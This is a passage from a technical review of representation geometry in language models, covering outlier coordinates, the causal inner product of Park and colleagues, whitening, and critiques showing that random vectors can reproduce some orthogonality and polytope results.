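The first signs of preferred axes in language models were outlier coordinates. Tim Dettmers found that in large transformers, a few residual-stream coordinates take values up to 20 times larger than the rest. If the axes were arbitrary, a strong feature should spread over many coordinates. Elhage and colleagues looked for the cause of the outliers in a 200-million-parameter model, where a typical layer had 20 to 60 of them among its 1,280 coordinates.

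Elhage and colleagues measured kurtosis, which is 3 for a Gaussian distribution and higher for one with heavy tails. Randomly oriented features should give a kurtosis of about 3, and the model's was far higher. Replacing LayerNorm with a normalisation that has no preferred axes did not remove the outliers. Rounding could not explain them either, because rotating the trained model barely changed its loss. That left Adam as the most likely cause, though they did not claim to have proved it.

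Caples and Neuhaus, in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, trained the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories with Adam and with gradient descent plus momentum. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near zero with gradient descent, which needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. This is strong evidence that Adam was necessary for the outliers in that model.

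Adam is probably not the only cause of outliers in larger models. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) found outliers with every normalisation layer it tried, including one without gains, provided the layer came before each block. *Beyond Outliers* (2025) compared optimisers by the ratio of the largest activation to the median. Muon had the lowest ratio, but the ratio rose with the learning rate for every optimiser. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) found small differences between models fine-tuned with Muon and with Adam.

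The optimiser also affects geometry beyond the outliers. In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained language models of 124 and 354 million parameters with Muon and with Adam. The Muon-trained models' hidden states had a higher effective rank than the Adam-trained models', meaning their variance was spread more evenly over orthogonal directions.

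### Do the preferred axes carry meaning?

The outliers are weak evidence that the axes training favours are the features. In a state with 1,280 coordinates, a single coordinate 20 times the standard deviation of the others raises the kurtosis from 3 to about 74, even if the others are Gaussian. High kurtosis shows that a few axes are unusual, but it gives very little information about the rest.

The unusual axes may not represent concepts either. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) argues that outliers serve to rescale the other coordinates. A very large coordinate increases ‖h‖, so RMSNorm shrinks the rest. Adding a learned scaling vector before RMSNorm, which could do the same rescaling, removed the persistent outlier and reduced the peak activation from 1,960 to 988. Caples and Neuhaus do mention early evidence that features found by sparse autoencoders line up with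 outlier coordinates, but give no data.

Models also train well without a common set of axes. Elhage and colleagues inserted fixed random rotations wherever a layer read from or wrote to the residual stream. One version used a different rotation for each read and write. The loss matched the ordinary model's, and the stream's kurtosis was almost exactly 3, the value for a Gaussian. They concluded that the special role of the standard axes in ordinary models is a side effect of training.

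However, *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) found that Adam did significantly worse when all the weights of a GPT-2 model were rotated together. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) found that random rotations matter much less for ResNets, a type of image network, and that some structured rotations improve Adam's performance. Rotating all the weights together mixes weights from different parts of the network, whereas Elhage and colleagues rotated only the residual stream. Adam seems to benefit from treating different weights separately, but not from any particular axes in the stream.

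If individual axes carried meaning, we might also expect separately trained models to share them. Sweeney looked for matching coordinates, allowing for reordering and sign changes. Models fine-tuned from the same base kept 96% to 100% of their coordinates in place. Between separate pretraining runs, such as Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, only 0.5% to 3.1% of coordinates had a stable match.

### Are the angles stable across models?

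One objection to the reparameterisation argument is that the angles in a trained model are facts about that model, even if other models could compute the same function with different angles. Yao and colleagues accept this, but reply that such an angle is a property of the weights together with the training procedure that produced them, so anyone drawing a more general conclusion has to show that the angle is stable across seeds and training runs. They add that researchers rarely do this.

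Murphy and Brostow provide some of the missing evidence. For each word, they calculated the vector at a given layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, averaged over contexts. They then compared the pairwise cosines of 1,456 such vectors across 23 language models from five families. Their score averages 0 for unrelated sets of cosines and is 1 for proportional ones. Between models from different families, the score rose from 0.50 at the first layer to 0.78 in late layers, compared with 0.002 when the words were shuffled. The unembeddings alone scored 0.64, so the intermediate layers add to the agreement. Word co-occurrence statistics explain only a little of the agreement, since the score was still 0.72 after they were removed.

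They also tested whether a rotation could map vectors from one model to another. They fitted the rotation on 6,000 words, used it to transfer the vectors of 300 others, and steered the receiving model with the transferred vectors. The table gives the rank correlation between these vectors' side effects on other words' probabilities and those of the receiving model's own vectors.

| Map between models | Middle layers | Late layers |
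|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Rotation after whitening each model | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Best linear map | 0.85 | 0.78 |

A rotation achieves about 92% of what the best linear map does. Unlike linear maps in general, rotations preserve angles, so most of what transfers between these models is compatible with shared angles. Whitening each model closes nearly all of the remaining gap, which suggests that the models differ mainly in how far they stretch particular axes.

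The agreement is approximate, though, and it describes a large set of words rather than any particular pair. Steering two models from different families, each with its own vector for the same word, produced side effects that correlated at only about 0.44 to 0.51. Normalisation also doesn't explain why separate models agree, because it fixes angles only within each model. Murphy and Brostow conjecture that models trained on the same world learn the same relations among concepts. But the models also have broadly similar architectures and training methods, and the comparison does not separate the effect of those similarities from the effect of a shared world.

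Murphy and Brostow also fitted a rotation to the average hidden states for 6,000 words and used it to transfer vectors for seven character traits between four chat models. The transferred vectors had on average 57% of the effect of the receiving model's own vectors, with an uncertainty range of 38% to 78%.

The late-layer agreement score between families rose from 0.78 with ordinary cosines to 0.91 when Murphy and Brostow weighted the word vectors by the covariance of the hidden states. This weighting makes the comparison unaffected by any invertible change of coordinates. With the same hidden states but randomly initialised layers, the score was 0.54.

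## How does the causal inner product make concept directions orthogonal?

Normalisation layers give the angles in the residual stream definite values, but those angles need not reflect how concepts relate to each other. Park and colleagues (ICML 2024) instead started by deciding which concepts should have orthogonal directions, then looked for an inner product that makes those directions orthogonal.

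### Concepts as pairs of words

In this framework, a concept is a property of the next word that can change while everything else about the word stays the same. The context influences the concept's value, and the value influences which word comes next. The framework covers only concepts with two values and defines each by a list of word pairs that differ only in that value, such as "man" and "woman" or "king" and "queen". It also assumes that the value can be read from the word, so "king" always counts as male.

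The pairs are ordered, so male⇒female is the opposite of female⇒male, and a concept's direction is a ray rather than a line. If a concept has a direction W, subtracting the first unembedding vector from the second in each of its pairs gives a positive multiple of W.

Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely whatever the value of the other. Gender and language are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not separable, because no word can be both French and Russian. The definition depends on which combinations are possible, not on how often they occur in text.

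### Reading a concept and changing it

The first theorem, on measurement, is the result from the first section that W acts as a probe for the concept. The log-odds of the second word in a pair against the first are αλᵀW, where λ is the context vector and α is a positive number that depends on the pair.

The second theorem concerns intervention. Let λ_W be the direction, introduced in the first section, that separates pairs of contexts such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England". Moving along λ_W has to raise the odds of the female word in each pair and leave the odds of French against English alone. By the log-odds formula, this means

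λ_WᵀW > 0 and λ_WᵀZ = 0

for the direction Z of every concept that is separable from gender. Adding cλ_W to any context vector then changes the gender log-odds in proportion to c, and changes the language log-odds by zero. In the four-word example Z is (1, 1), so the second condition leaves only multiples of (1, −1), and the first condition selects the positive ones. One of these is (2, −2), the steering vector from the first section.

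The theorem covers only the choice between the two words in a pair. Suppose we add a fifth word, neutral in both gender and language, at the centre of the other four, (1.5, 0.5). In a context where all five words are equally likely, adding (2, −2) reduces the neutral word's probability from 20% to 6%. The French words' combined probability rises from 40% to 47%, although the log-odds of "roi" against "king" and of "reine" against "queen" do not change.

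In their 2026 paper, which moves to information geometry, Park and colleagues also point out that the constant logit differences in their earlier work do not imply constant probabilities. Some later work has overlooked this distinction. For example, *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) builds on the causal inner product but defines a concept's direction as one that leaves the probability of every separable concept unchanged, which is a stronger condition than the theorem supports.

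### An inner product that unites the two directions

A concept now has two directions, W for reading it and λ_W for changing it. Park and colleagues define a causal inner product as any inner product under which

WᵀMZ = 0

for every pair of causally separable concepts. They then prove that multiplying by M turns the first direction into the second, so that MW points the same way as λ_W.

The proof assumes that W has d − 1 separable partners whose directions, together with W, form a basis of the d-dimensional space. The steering direction λ_W must have a zero dot product with each partner. This gives d − 1 conditions on a vector with d entries, so the solutions form a line, and the requirement λ_WᵀW > 0 restricts λ_W to one half of it. MW lies on that half because (MW)ᵀZ = WᵀMZ = 0 for every partner Z, and (MW)ᵀW = WᵀMW > 0.

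For the four words, take the inner product defined by the matrix M with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 5). The gender direction W and the language direction Z are orthogonal under this inner product, because MZ = (0, 4) and so WᵀMZ = 0. Adding MW = (2, −2) steers gender without changing the language log-odds, and adding MZ steers language without changing the gender log-odds.

A change of coordinates makes the effect easier to picture. Let A have rows (1, −1) and (0, 2), so that AᵀA = M, and apply it to the word vectors:

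| | king | queen | roi | reine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original coordinates | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | (3, 1) |
| After applying A | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (2, 2) |

In the new coordinates, the slanted parallelogram is a square. The compensating change to the context space turns the steering vector (2, −2) into (2, 0), which is also the gender direction. The probe and steering vector are now the same, so the ordinary dot product works for everything.

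Given M, one can compute a steering vector from word pairs alone. This is useful because word pairs are much easier to collect than pairs of prompts that differ in exactly one concept.

### From orthogonality to a formula

The definition does not explain how to find M. In principle one could estimate the directions of d concepts and solve for a matrix that makes them orthogonal. In LLaMA-2-7B, the model that Park and colleagues studied, d is 4,096, and they judged this infeasible. Instead they derived M from the covariance of the unembedding vectors, Σ = Cov(γ), which anyone with access to the model can compute. The derivation rests on three assumptions:

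- a causal inner product exists;
- there are d concepts, each separable from all the others, whose directions form a basis;
- if we draw a word uniformly from the vocabulary, its readings λ_iᵀγ and λ_jᵀγ for any two of these concepts are uncorrelated.

The idea behind the third assumption is that knowing a random word is French gives hardly any information about whether it refers to a man or a woman. Park and colleagues specify that the word is drawn from the vocabulary because running text may contain accidental correlations.

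Let G be the matrix whose columns are the d concept directions, each scaled to length one under M. Orthogonality and unit length together mean

GᵀMG = I, and therefore M⁻¹ = GGᵀ.

The steering directions are the columns of MG, by the previous theorem. Since the readings are uncorrelated, their covariance matrix is diagonal:

GᵀMΣMG = D⁻¹

where D is a diagonal matrix with positive entries. The first equation also gives MG = G⁻ᵀ. Substituting this into the second yields

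Σ = GD⁻¹Gᵀ

If we choose D = I, the right-hand side becomes GGᵀ, which is M⁻¹. So

M = Cov(γ)⁻¹

This is the whitening matrix mentioned at the end of the second section, now justified by an argument about concepts. The four words satisfy the assumptions. Their covariance matrix has rows (1.25, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.25), and its inverse is the matrix used above, with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 5).

Adding one word to the vocabulary is enough to violate the third assumption. If we add a second French word for a man, with the same vector as "roi", gender and language are as separable as before, but French words are now more often male than English ones, which changes the covariance. Under the new Cov(γ)⁻¹, the cosine between gender and language is 0.17 rather than zero, and the steering vector for gender also makes French slightly more likely. The formula therefore produces a causal inner product only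 if the vocabulary has the right balance of words.

### The d free parameters

Park and colleagues set D = I, but they say they have no principle for choosing D. A symmetric d × d matrix has d(d + 1)/2 free entries, and making d directions mutually orthogonal imposes d(d − 1)/2 conditions, so d free parameters remain (4,096 in LLaMA-2-7B). One of these only rescales every length by the same factor, but the others can change angles.

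With two concepts, every causal inner product has the form

M⁻¹ = aWWᵀ + bZZᵀ

for some positive a and b. Under this M, W has length 1/√a, Z has length 1/√b, and they are orthogonal whatever a and b are. In the picture above, orthogonality turns the parallelogram into a rectangle without settling how long its sides are. The cosine between W and the diagonal W + Z, which leads from "king" to "reine", is

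cos(W, W + Z) = √(b / (a + b))

| | a = b | a = 9b | b = 9a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of W and Z | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cosine of W and W + Z | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| Nearest word to "king" | "queen" and "roi" tie | "queen" | "roi" |
| Steering direction for gender | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |

In the last row, the free parameters change the length of MW but not its direction, so the steering direction that changes gender without changing language stays the same. The parameters do affect any comparison that involves a mixture of concepts. For example, "king" can be more similar to either "queen" or "roi", depending on which causal inner product is used.

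The choice D = I sets the unit of length along each concept's direction to one standard deviation of that concept's reading over the vocabulary. For the four words this gives a = b = ¼, because half of them are female and half are French. If instead one word in ten were French, with gender still balanced within each language, the same formula would give a = 0.25 and b = 0.09, and the cosine of W with W + Z would fall from 0.71 to 0.51. The two concepts would be the same, and only the proportion of French words would have changed. A tokeniser's designers choose the vocabulary largely for efficiency, so it is a rather odd thing for conceptual similarity to depend on.

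### More concepts than dimensions

At most d directions can be mutually orthogonal, so no exact causal inner product exists if a model represents more than d concepts that are all separable from one another. The derivation above also needs at least d such concepts to form a basis, so it works only if there are exactly d.

Suppose we add capitalised versions of the words, "King", "Queen", "Roi" and "Reine", to the four-word plane, with a capitalisation direction also in that plane. Capitalisation is separable from both gender and language, so its direction would have to be orthogonal to both W and Z, but the only vector in the plane that satisfies this is the zero vector.

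A different choice of M would not help, because the problem affects steering itself. Among any d + 1 directions, at least one is a linear combination of the others. Any vector that leaves the other concepts' log-odds unchanged also leaves that concept's log-odds unchanged. So at least one of the d + 1 concepts cannot be steered without changing the log-odds of another.

Real models are probably in this position. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) note that a model's dimension is typically much smaller than the number of concepts it represents. In *Frame Representation Hypothesis*, Valois, Souza and colleagues (2024) note that a model's concept vectors do not form a basis, partly because words fall into groups in many overlapping ways. However, nobody has counted how many concepts in a given model are mutually separable.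 Cov(γ)⁻¹ may also still be approximately causal for the concepts people care about, because a space of 4,096 dimensions can hold far more than 4,096 nearly orthogonal directions.

### The experiments on LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues tested the formula on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2-7B, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The concepts included verb endings, plurals, comparatives, countries and capitals, gender, capitalisation, word frequency and four pairs of languages. Most of the word pairs came from an existing set of analogy questions, and ChatGPT-4 generated the pairs for eight concepts. The lists were short, with 63 pairs for noun⇒plural, 11 for male⇒female and 4 for pronoun⇒possessive. They took each concept's direction to be the average difference over its pairs.

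The first experiment tested whether the concepts have directions. It left out each word pair in turn, computed the concept's direction from the other pairs, and projected the left-out pair's difference onto that direction. It then compared these projections with those of the differences between 100,000 random pairs of words. For 26 of the 27 concepts, the real pairs lined up with the direction much better than the random ones. The exception was thing⇒part, with pairs such as "bus" and "seats". Thing⇒colour ("ant", "black") passed, perhaps because colour words form a class of their own while parts of things have little in common.

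The second experiment is the main test of the inner product. Park and colleagues computed the causal inner product between each pair of concept directions and displayed the absolute values as a heatmap. Most of the 351 values were close to zero. The larger ones appeared in blocks where the concepts were related, such as the ten verb concepts and the four language pairs. Capitalisation overlapped with every language pair except French⇒Spanish, which makes sense because German capitalises all nouns, English capitalises only proper nouns, and French and Spanish have similar rules.

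In an appendix they also checked the third assumption of the derivation. Over the vocabulary, the readings for gender and for English⇒French were uncorrelated, while the readings for two verb endings were correlated. This is not independent evidence. If λ_W = Σ⁻¹W and λ_Z = Σ⁻¹Z, the covariance of the two readings is

λ_WᵀΣλ_Z = WᵀΣ⁻¹Z

which is the same number as the corresponding entry of the heatmap. Nor could 27 concepts, several of them not separable from each other, test the assumption that 4,096 mutually separable ones exist.

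A third experiment used the directions as probes. The French⇒Spanish direction separated passages of French Wikipedia from passages of Spanish Wikipedia, but the male⇒female direction did not. This result supports the measurement theorem. It isn't evidence for any particular choice of M, because applying a probe to a context vector requires no inner product.

In the fourth experiment, Park and colleagues steered the model by adding multiples of MW to the context vector. They used 15 contexts for which the model's top prediction was "king", such as "Long live the". Steering towards female raised the log-odds of "queen" against "king" and left the log-odds of "King" against "king" roughly unchanged. Steering towards upper case did the reverse, and steering from French to Spanish changed neither much. The table shows the five most likely next tokens after "Long live the" as the strength of the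 gender vector increases.

| Rank | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | king | Queen | queen | queen |
| 2 | King | queen | Queen | Queen |
| 3 | Queen | king | _ | lady |
| 4 | queen | King | lady | woman |
| 5 | _ | _ | king | women |

The intervention clearly works and replaces "king" with sensible words, but it also affects capitalisation. "Queen" ranks above "queen" at strengths 0 and 0.1, and below it from 0.2 onwards. This order could not have changed if the gender vector had no effect on capitalisation. In another context, "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the top word after strong steering was "woman", with "queen" second.

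Park and colleagues also did not report what happens in the steering experiment when one adds W itself instead of MW, so we can't tell whether the causal inner product gives better steering vectors than the ordinary dot product. The success of MW shows only that it gives good ones in this model.

### Where the ordinary dot product nearly works

In heatmaps for LLaMA-2-7B, most separable concepts were, unexpectedly, nearly orthogonal under the ordinary dot product too, but the causal inner product did somewhat better. Under the dot product, the direction for word frequency overlapped with many concepts unrelated to frequency, and the causal inner product made these overlaps much smaller. It also revealed expected overlaps. English⇒French had a high causal inner product with French⇒German and French⇒Spanish, which also involve French, but a low dot product with both.

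In Gemma-2B, a small Google model, by contrast, the ordinary dot product did not capture the relations between concepts, while the causal inner product worked about as well as before. Gemma-2B uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score output tokens, which gives the angles between its stored vectors definite values, as the previous section explained. The heatmap suggests that these angles are of little use for comparing concepts.

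Park and colleagues offered tentative explanations for both results. In LLaMA-2, initialisation or some side effect of training may favour unembeddings that spread about equally in all directions. Σ and its inverse are then both close to multiples of the identity matrix, so the two inner products are almost the same. For Gemma, they suggested that the shared matrix may give the origin of the space a meaning. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the heatmaps use only differences between word vectors, and shifting the origin does not change those differences.

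Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, provide some support for the explanation of LLaMA-2. They examined the token matrices of the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions and found that their singular values lie in a narrow range, so whitening stretches all directions by similar amounts. They also computed concept directions with and without whitening and got nearly identical results. This second finding is weaker evidence than it looks, because the whitening matrix in their method affects only how much weight each pair of prompts receives in an average, so even a very uneven matrix might not change the average by much.

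Jiang and colleagues proposed a reason why training might produce this geometry. If a concept's steering direction λ_W is a multiple of W, the condition λ_WᵀZ = 0 becomes WᵀZ = 0, so separable concepts are orthogonal under the ordinary dot product. They proved that gradient descent aligns λ_W and W in a simplified training problem with a single concept. In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosine between the two directions was 0.97 to 0.99. In LLaMA-2, the two directions were more closely aligned when they belonged to the same concept than to different ones, but the cosines were much lower than in the simulations. The argument is consistent with gradient descent's implicit use of the ordinary inner product, but it would not explain Gemma-2B's geometry.

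### Beyond single words at the last layer

All the theorems apply only to the final context vector and to concepts that single tokens can express. "Princess", for example, is two tokens in LLaMA-2, so it has no unembedding vector and cannot be half of a pair. The French word "est" is a single token, but the same token begins "estuary" and "estrogen", which adds noise to any direction computed from it. Valois and colleagues estimate that for most models, single-token words make up less than 1% of the entries in a large multilingual dictionary.

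Many concepts have no word pairs. Nguyen and Leng give truthfulness as an example, since no single word makes "The earth is flat" untrue. Lee and colleagues mention a feature that Anthropic researchers found in one of their models for the Golden Gate Bridge, which has no natural opposite. Even a good pair can be ambiguous. Nguyen and Leng point out that "king" and "queen" differ in gender, first letter and rank in a pack of cards. Averaging over many pairs should reduce this problem, but may not do so reliably with lists as short as 4 or 11 pairs.

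Later work has relaxed the restriction to single tokens in two ways. Valois and colleagues represented a word as an ordered sequence of token vectors and compared these sequences with the same whitening matrix, which let them build concepts from a dictionary in the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Phi 3 model families. Nguyen and Leng averaged differences between the model's internal states on contrasting prompts instead of computing directions from unembedding vectors, so they did not need single-token pairs. The averaged difference is already a displacement, so it can be used as a steering vector without applying M. They repeated the king-to-queen experiment with Park and colleagues' word pairs as the prompts, and the log-odds moved as intended. They also used their method at earlier layers, where the theorems do not justify whitening with the unembedding covariance.

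Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, applied the original formula to three newer models, Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They computed a direction for each of the 28 pairs of eight European languages and for three concepts that do not concern language. Most pairs of directions with no language in common were nearly orthogonal. Whitening can produce this result in a high-dimensional space even for unrelated vectors, as the next section discusses, so they paid more attention to the exceptions. These mostly involved related languages, and directions involving German again overlapped with capitalisation.

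Their attempts at steering were less successful. Adding a language's vector shifted the log-odds of individual word pairs in the right direction, though the size of the shift varied between language pairs. It gave only limited control over the text the models generated.

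## Does the causal inner product reveal structure or create it?

In every model described so far, unrelated concepts have nearly orthogonal directions after whitening. This may be because the models represent those concepts separately, or because whitening makes almost any directions nearly orthogonal, regardless of what the words mean. Most of the debate has been about a second paper by the inventors of the causal inner product.

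### Hierarchies and polytopes

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) extended the framework from contrasts such as male⇒female to features such as "is an animal", which have no natural opposite. It uses whitened coordinates, where the ordinary dot product is the causal inner product.

They also set a stricter requirement for steering vectors. Adding the vector for "animal" to the context vector must make animal words more likely without changing the relative odds of any two animal words. If it favoured "dog" over "cat", it would partly represent dogs. By the log-odds formula, every animal word must have the same dot product with the animal vector. All other words must share a lower value, and shifting the origin sets that value to zero. The value for animal words gives the vector a length as well as a direction,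 so one category's vector can be subtracted from another's.

Two geometric claims follow. The first, about hierarchy, is that the animal vector is orthogonal to the steps from "animal" to "mammal" and from "mammal" to "bird", because making animal words more likely should not affect the relative likelihood of different animals. The second is that the vectors for a set of alternatives, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, are the corners of a polytope (a shape with flat sides).

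Park and colleagues tested both claims on Gemma-2B with WordNet, a database that sorts English words into nested categories. They used the 593 noun and 364 verb categories with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. For each category, they looked for a direction along which its words have a high average and a small spread. The cosine between a parent's vector and the step from parent to child was close to zero throughout the hierarchy, and LLaMA-3-8B gave similar results. Like the original framework, the method covers only the last layer and single-token words. It therefore can't handle "Babe Ruth" as a baseball player, an example from *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026).

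### The same results from nonsense

Golechha and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, ran the same code on other word lists. One list grouped emotion words into six categories, including joy and sadness. Another had five nonsense categories, each with about a hundred unrelated things such as "toaster", "penguin" and "cactus". The plots looked much like those for animals. Joy words had projections near zero on the sadness direction, although the researchers expected negative ones. The nonsense categories showed the same orthogonality and also formed polytopes. The animal categories still showed orthogonality and formed polytopes when random vectors replaced Gemma's unembeddings.

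The existence of a polytope is no evidence about the categories, because a handful of vectors in 2,048 dimensions will practically always form one. Any three points that don't lie on a line form a triangle, and any four that don't lie in a plane form a tetrahedron. The polytope's size might be evidence, though. One reader of *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the critique, repeated the test with random tokens from Gemma's vocabulary. These also formed polytopes, but the corners lay closer to the centre than those of the animal categories.

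For orthogonality, the critics' argument depends on how the number of tokens k compares with the dimension n. If n is at least k, whitening can make all the token vectors orthogonal, and the hierarchy claim then holds for any categories whatever. Take six orthogonal token vectors a to f of length one, a parent category P containing a, b and c, and a child category C containing only a. With each category's vector as the average of its tokens,

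P·C = 1/3 and P·P = 3 × 1/9 = 1/3

so P·(C − P) = 0. (Golechha and colleagues used the sum of the tokens, for which the product is −2, but the average is what Park and colleagues' definition of length requires. Whitening with centring also gives each pair of tokens a cosine of −1/5 rather than zero, but P·(C − P) is still zero.)

Gemma-2B has about 256,000 token vectors in 2,048 dimensions, so whitening can't make them all orthogonal. But the cosine between two random directions in n dimensions has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√n, which is about 0.022 here, so about 95% of random pairs meet at an angle between 87.5 and 92.5 degrees. Golechha and colleagues conclude that near-orthogonality means little unless the cosines are clearly smaller than this baseline.

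Whitening pushes any vocabulary towards the same baseline. Let G be the k × n matrix whose rows are the whitened vectors g(y), so that GᵀG = kI. The sum of the squared dot products over all pairs of tokens is

Σ (g(y)ᵀg(y′))² = tr((GᵀG)²) = k²n

The average over the k² pairs is therefore n. The average squared length is also n, so if all the vectors are equally long, the average squared cosine is n/n² = 1/n. No arrangement of equally long vectors has a lower average. Some pairs can still have large cosines if most have very small ones, so structure is still possible. But whitening produces a heatmap that is mostly near zero by default.

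The critics mistakenly say that the definition of a causal inner product allows a form that is zero for every pair of distinct vectors. Such a form isn't an inner product, because for any nonzero u, the vectors u and 2u are distinct, but their inner product is twice that of u with itself, which must be positive. The critics' main argument doesn't rely on this remark.

### Whitening the four words

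The four-word example shows the problem in just two dimensions. Its words form a parallelogram with sides W (gender) and Z (language). For any parallelogram with corners 0, u, v and u + v, the covariance is ¼(uuᵀ + vvᵀ), and its inverse M satisfies

uᵀMv = 0 and uᵀMu = vᵀMv = 4

Whitening therefore turns every parallelogram into a square, whichever words are at the corners.

The diagonals of a square are also orthogonal. Here they run from "king" to "reine" (W + Z) and from "queen" to "roi" (Z − W), and whitening changes their cosine from −0.45 to 0. But each diagonal changes both gender and language, so neither expresses a single concept. The angles alone therefore don't distinguish the sides, which do express single concepts, from the diagonals.

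Rearranging the words can't produce evidence against orthogonality either. There are 24 ways to assign the four words to the four corners. In 8 of them, the average gender step and the average language step are both nonzero, and they are orthogonal after whitening. In the other 16, one of the two averages is zero, so the angle between them is undefined.

The right angle does depend on the vocabulary, however. As the previous section showed, a second word with the same vector as "roi" raises the cosine of gender and language to 0.17, and counting "queen" twice does the same. To see why, write each word as wW + zZ, where w is 1 for female words and z is 1 for French ones. Inverting the covariance of w and z gives

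cos(W, Z) = −corr(w, z)

The cosine is therefore minus the correlation between "female" and "French" over the vocabulary.

| Copies of "queen" | Correlation of female and French | Cosine of gender and language | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 90° |
| 2 | −0.17 | 0.17 | 80° |
| 10 | −0.41 | 0.41 | 66° |

Real vocabularies have several tokens for many words, such as "queen" and "Queen", each with and without a leading space. A different tokeniser would have different duplicates and could therefore give different angles.

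### Park's reply and the new baselines

Park replied that the critics had plotted joy words against the sadness direction without estimating a vector for joy. He used their word lists to estimate both vectors and found a cosine of 0.22 between them, about ten times the random baseline, so joy and sadness are neither orthogonal nor opposite. This fits the theory, in which both vectors contain the vector for "emotion", just as "mammal" and "bird" both contain the vector for "animal". The theory also predicts the joy words' near-zero projections on the sadness direction, because any word outside a category should have a projection of zero, whether it is an opposite or unrelated. Golechha reported that the authors also expected some contexts to make both kinds of word more likely. He still worried about what this means for steering. The framework does offer a vector from sadness to joy, which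 is the difference between the two category vectors.

Park agreed that the first version of the paper lacked baselines, and the revised version added two. The first baseline replaced each parent with a random category, which moved the cosine between the parent and the step from parent to child far from zero. Park and colleagues took this as a sign that high-dimensional geometry did not explain their result. But high-dimensional geometry also predicts a cosine far from zero here. If the child's vector c and the random parent's vector p are orthogonal and equally long, the cosine between c − p and p is −0.71, because c − p contains −p. This baseline therefore can't rule out high-dimensional geometry as the explanation.

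In the second, more useful baseline, Park and colleagues shuffled the unembeddings, randomly giving each token another token's vector, and kept the word lists. The steps from parent to child were still orthogonal to the parents. They explained this with much the same arithmetic as in the six-token example, which requires only that the parent category contain all the child's words. They then broke this inclusion by estimating each category from its own random 70% of words. The cosine between step and parent fell to around −0.2 with the shuffled vectors but stayed near zero with the real ones.

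The drop to −0.2 is close to what random vectors should give. If all word vectors are orthogonal and equally long, and the child has half as many words as its parent, the expected cosine is −0.24, because the two averages now include partly different words. The averages of real categories hardly change from one sample to another, so the test shows that words in the same category share a component, which is a fact about the trained model.

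If we gave every category a random vector and made each word the sum of the vectors for all its categories, the resulting vectors would also pass the test, at least approximately. Passing the test therefore doesn't show that the model arranges its vectors to keep steering free of side effects.

### Which results would random vectors also give?

The most convincing evidence in the paper comes from words that Park and colleagues left out when they estimated each category's vector. These words had projections close to the value the theory predicts for members of the category, while random words had projections close to zero. After shuffling, the left-out words also had projections near zero, so random vectors do not reproduce this result.

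But this result hardly depends on the causal inner product. The fitted direction acts as a probe, and with enough words to estimate the covariance within each category, its readings would stay the same under any invertible change of coordinates. Because there were far fewer words than dimensions, the method had to adjust the covariance estimate in a way that depends somewhat on the coordinates. Yao and colleagues make a related point, that the linear representation hypothesis does not itself involve an inner product, although the evidence for it does.

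Block structure among related concepts is partly evidence of meaning. After shuffling, parents and children still had similar vectors because they share words, but siblings such as "mammal" and "bird" did not, so the similarity between siblings comes from the trained vectors. The blocks in the original heatmaps for pairs of words, such as the one for verb endings, are harder to interpret. The differences between "walks" and "walk" and between "walking" and "walk" both subtract the vector for "walk", which would give them a cosine of about 0.5 even if the word vectors were random. This effect would be smaller for concepts whose lists share only some of their words.

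The steering results are mixed. Park and colleagues added a unit vector for each of three contrasts between parent categories and measured how the log-odds changed for the parent contrast and for a contrast between child categories.

| Direction added | Change for the parent contrast | Child contrast | Change for the child contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant⇒animal | 5.1 ± 1.2 | mammal⇒reptile | −0.1 ± 1.2 |
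| fluid⇒solid | 9.8 ± 1.1 | crystal⇒food | 0.4 ± 1.5 |
| scientist⇒contestant | 14.4 ± 0.9 | athlete⇒player | −0.2 ± 1.1 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations over pairs of words. After whitening, readings along any direction of length one have a variance of 1 across the vocabulary, so the difference between the readings of two random tokens has a standard deviation of about 1.4. Going from a mammal word to a reptile word therefore leaves the reading unchanged only on average, and the readings within individual pairs differ about as much as those of random pairs would.

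This test used the same words to estimate the direction and to measure its effect, so random vectors would also give a positive change for the parent contrast and an average near zero for the child contrast. With random vectors and N words on each side, the expected change for the parent is about √(2n/N), which is 9 for the smallest categories (50 words) and less for larger ones. The result for scientists and contestants is well above that, but the result for plants and animals may not be.

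Park and colleagues found that the hierarchy was orthogonal in Gemma under the causal inner product but not under the ordinary one. This comparison used all the words in each category, a setting where shuffled vectors are also orthogonal after whitening. It therefore shows that whitening has a large effect, but that effect may not reflect meaning.

### An explanation from word co-occurrence

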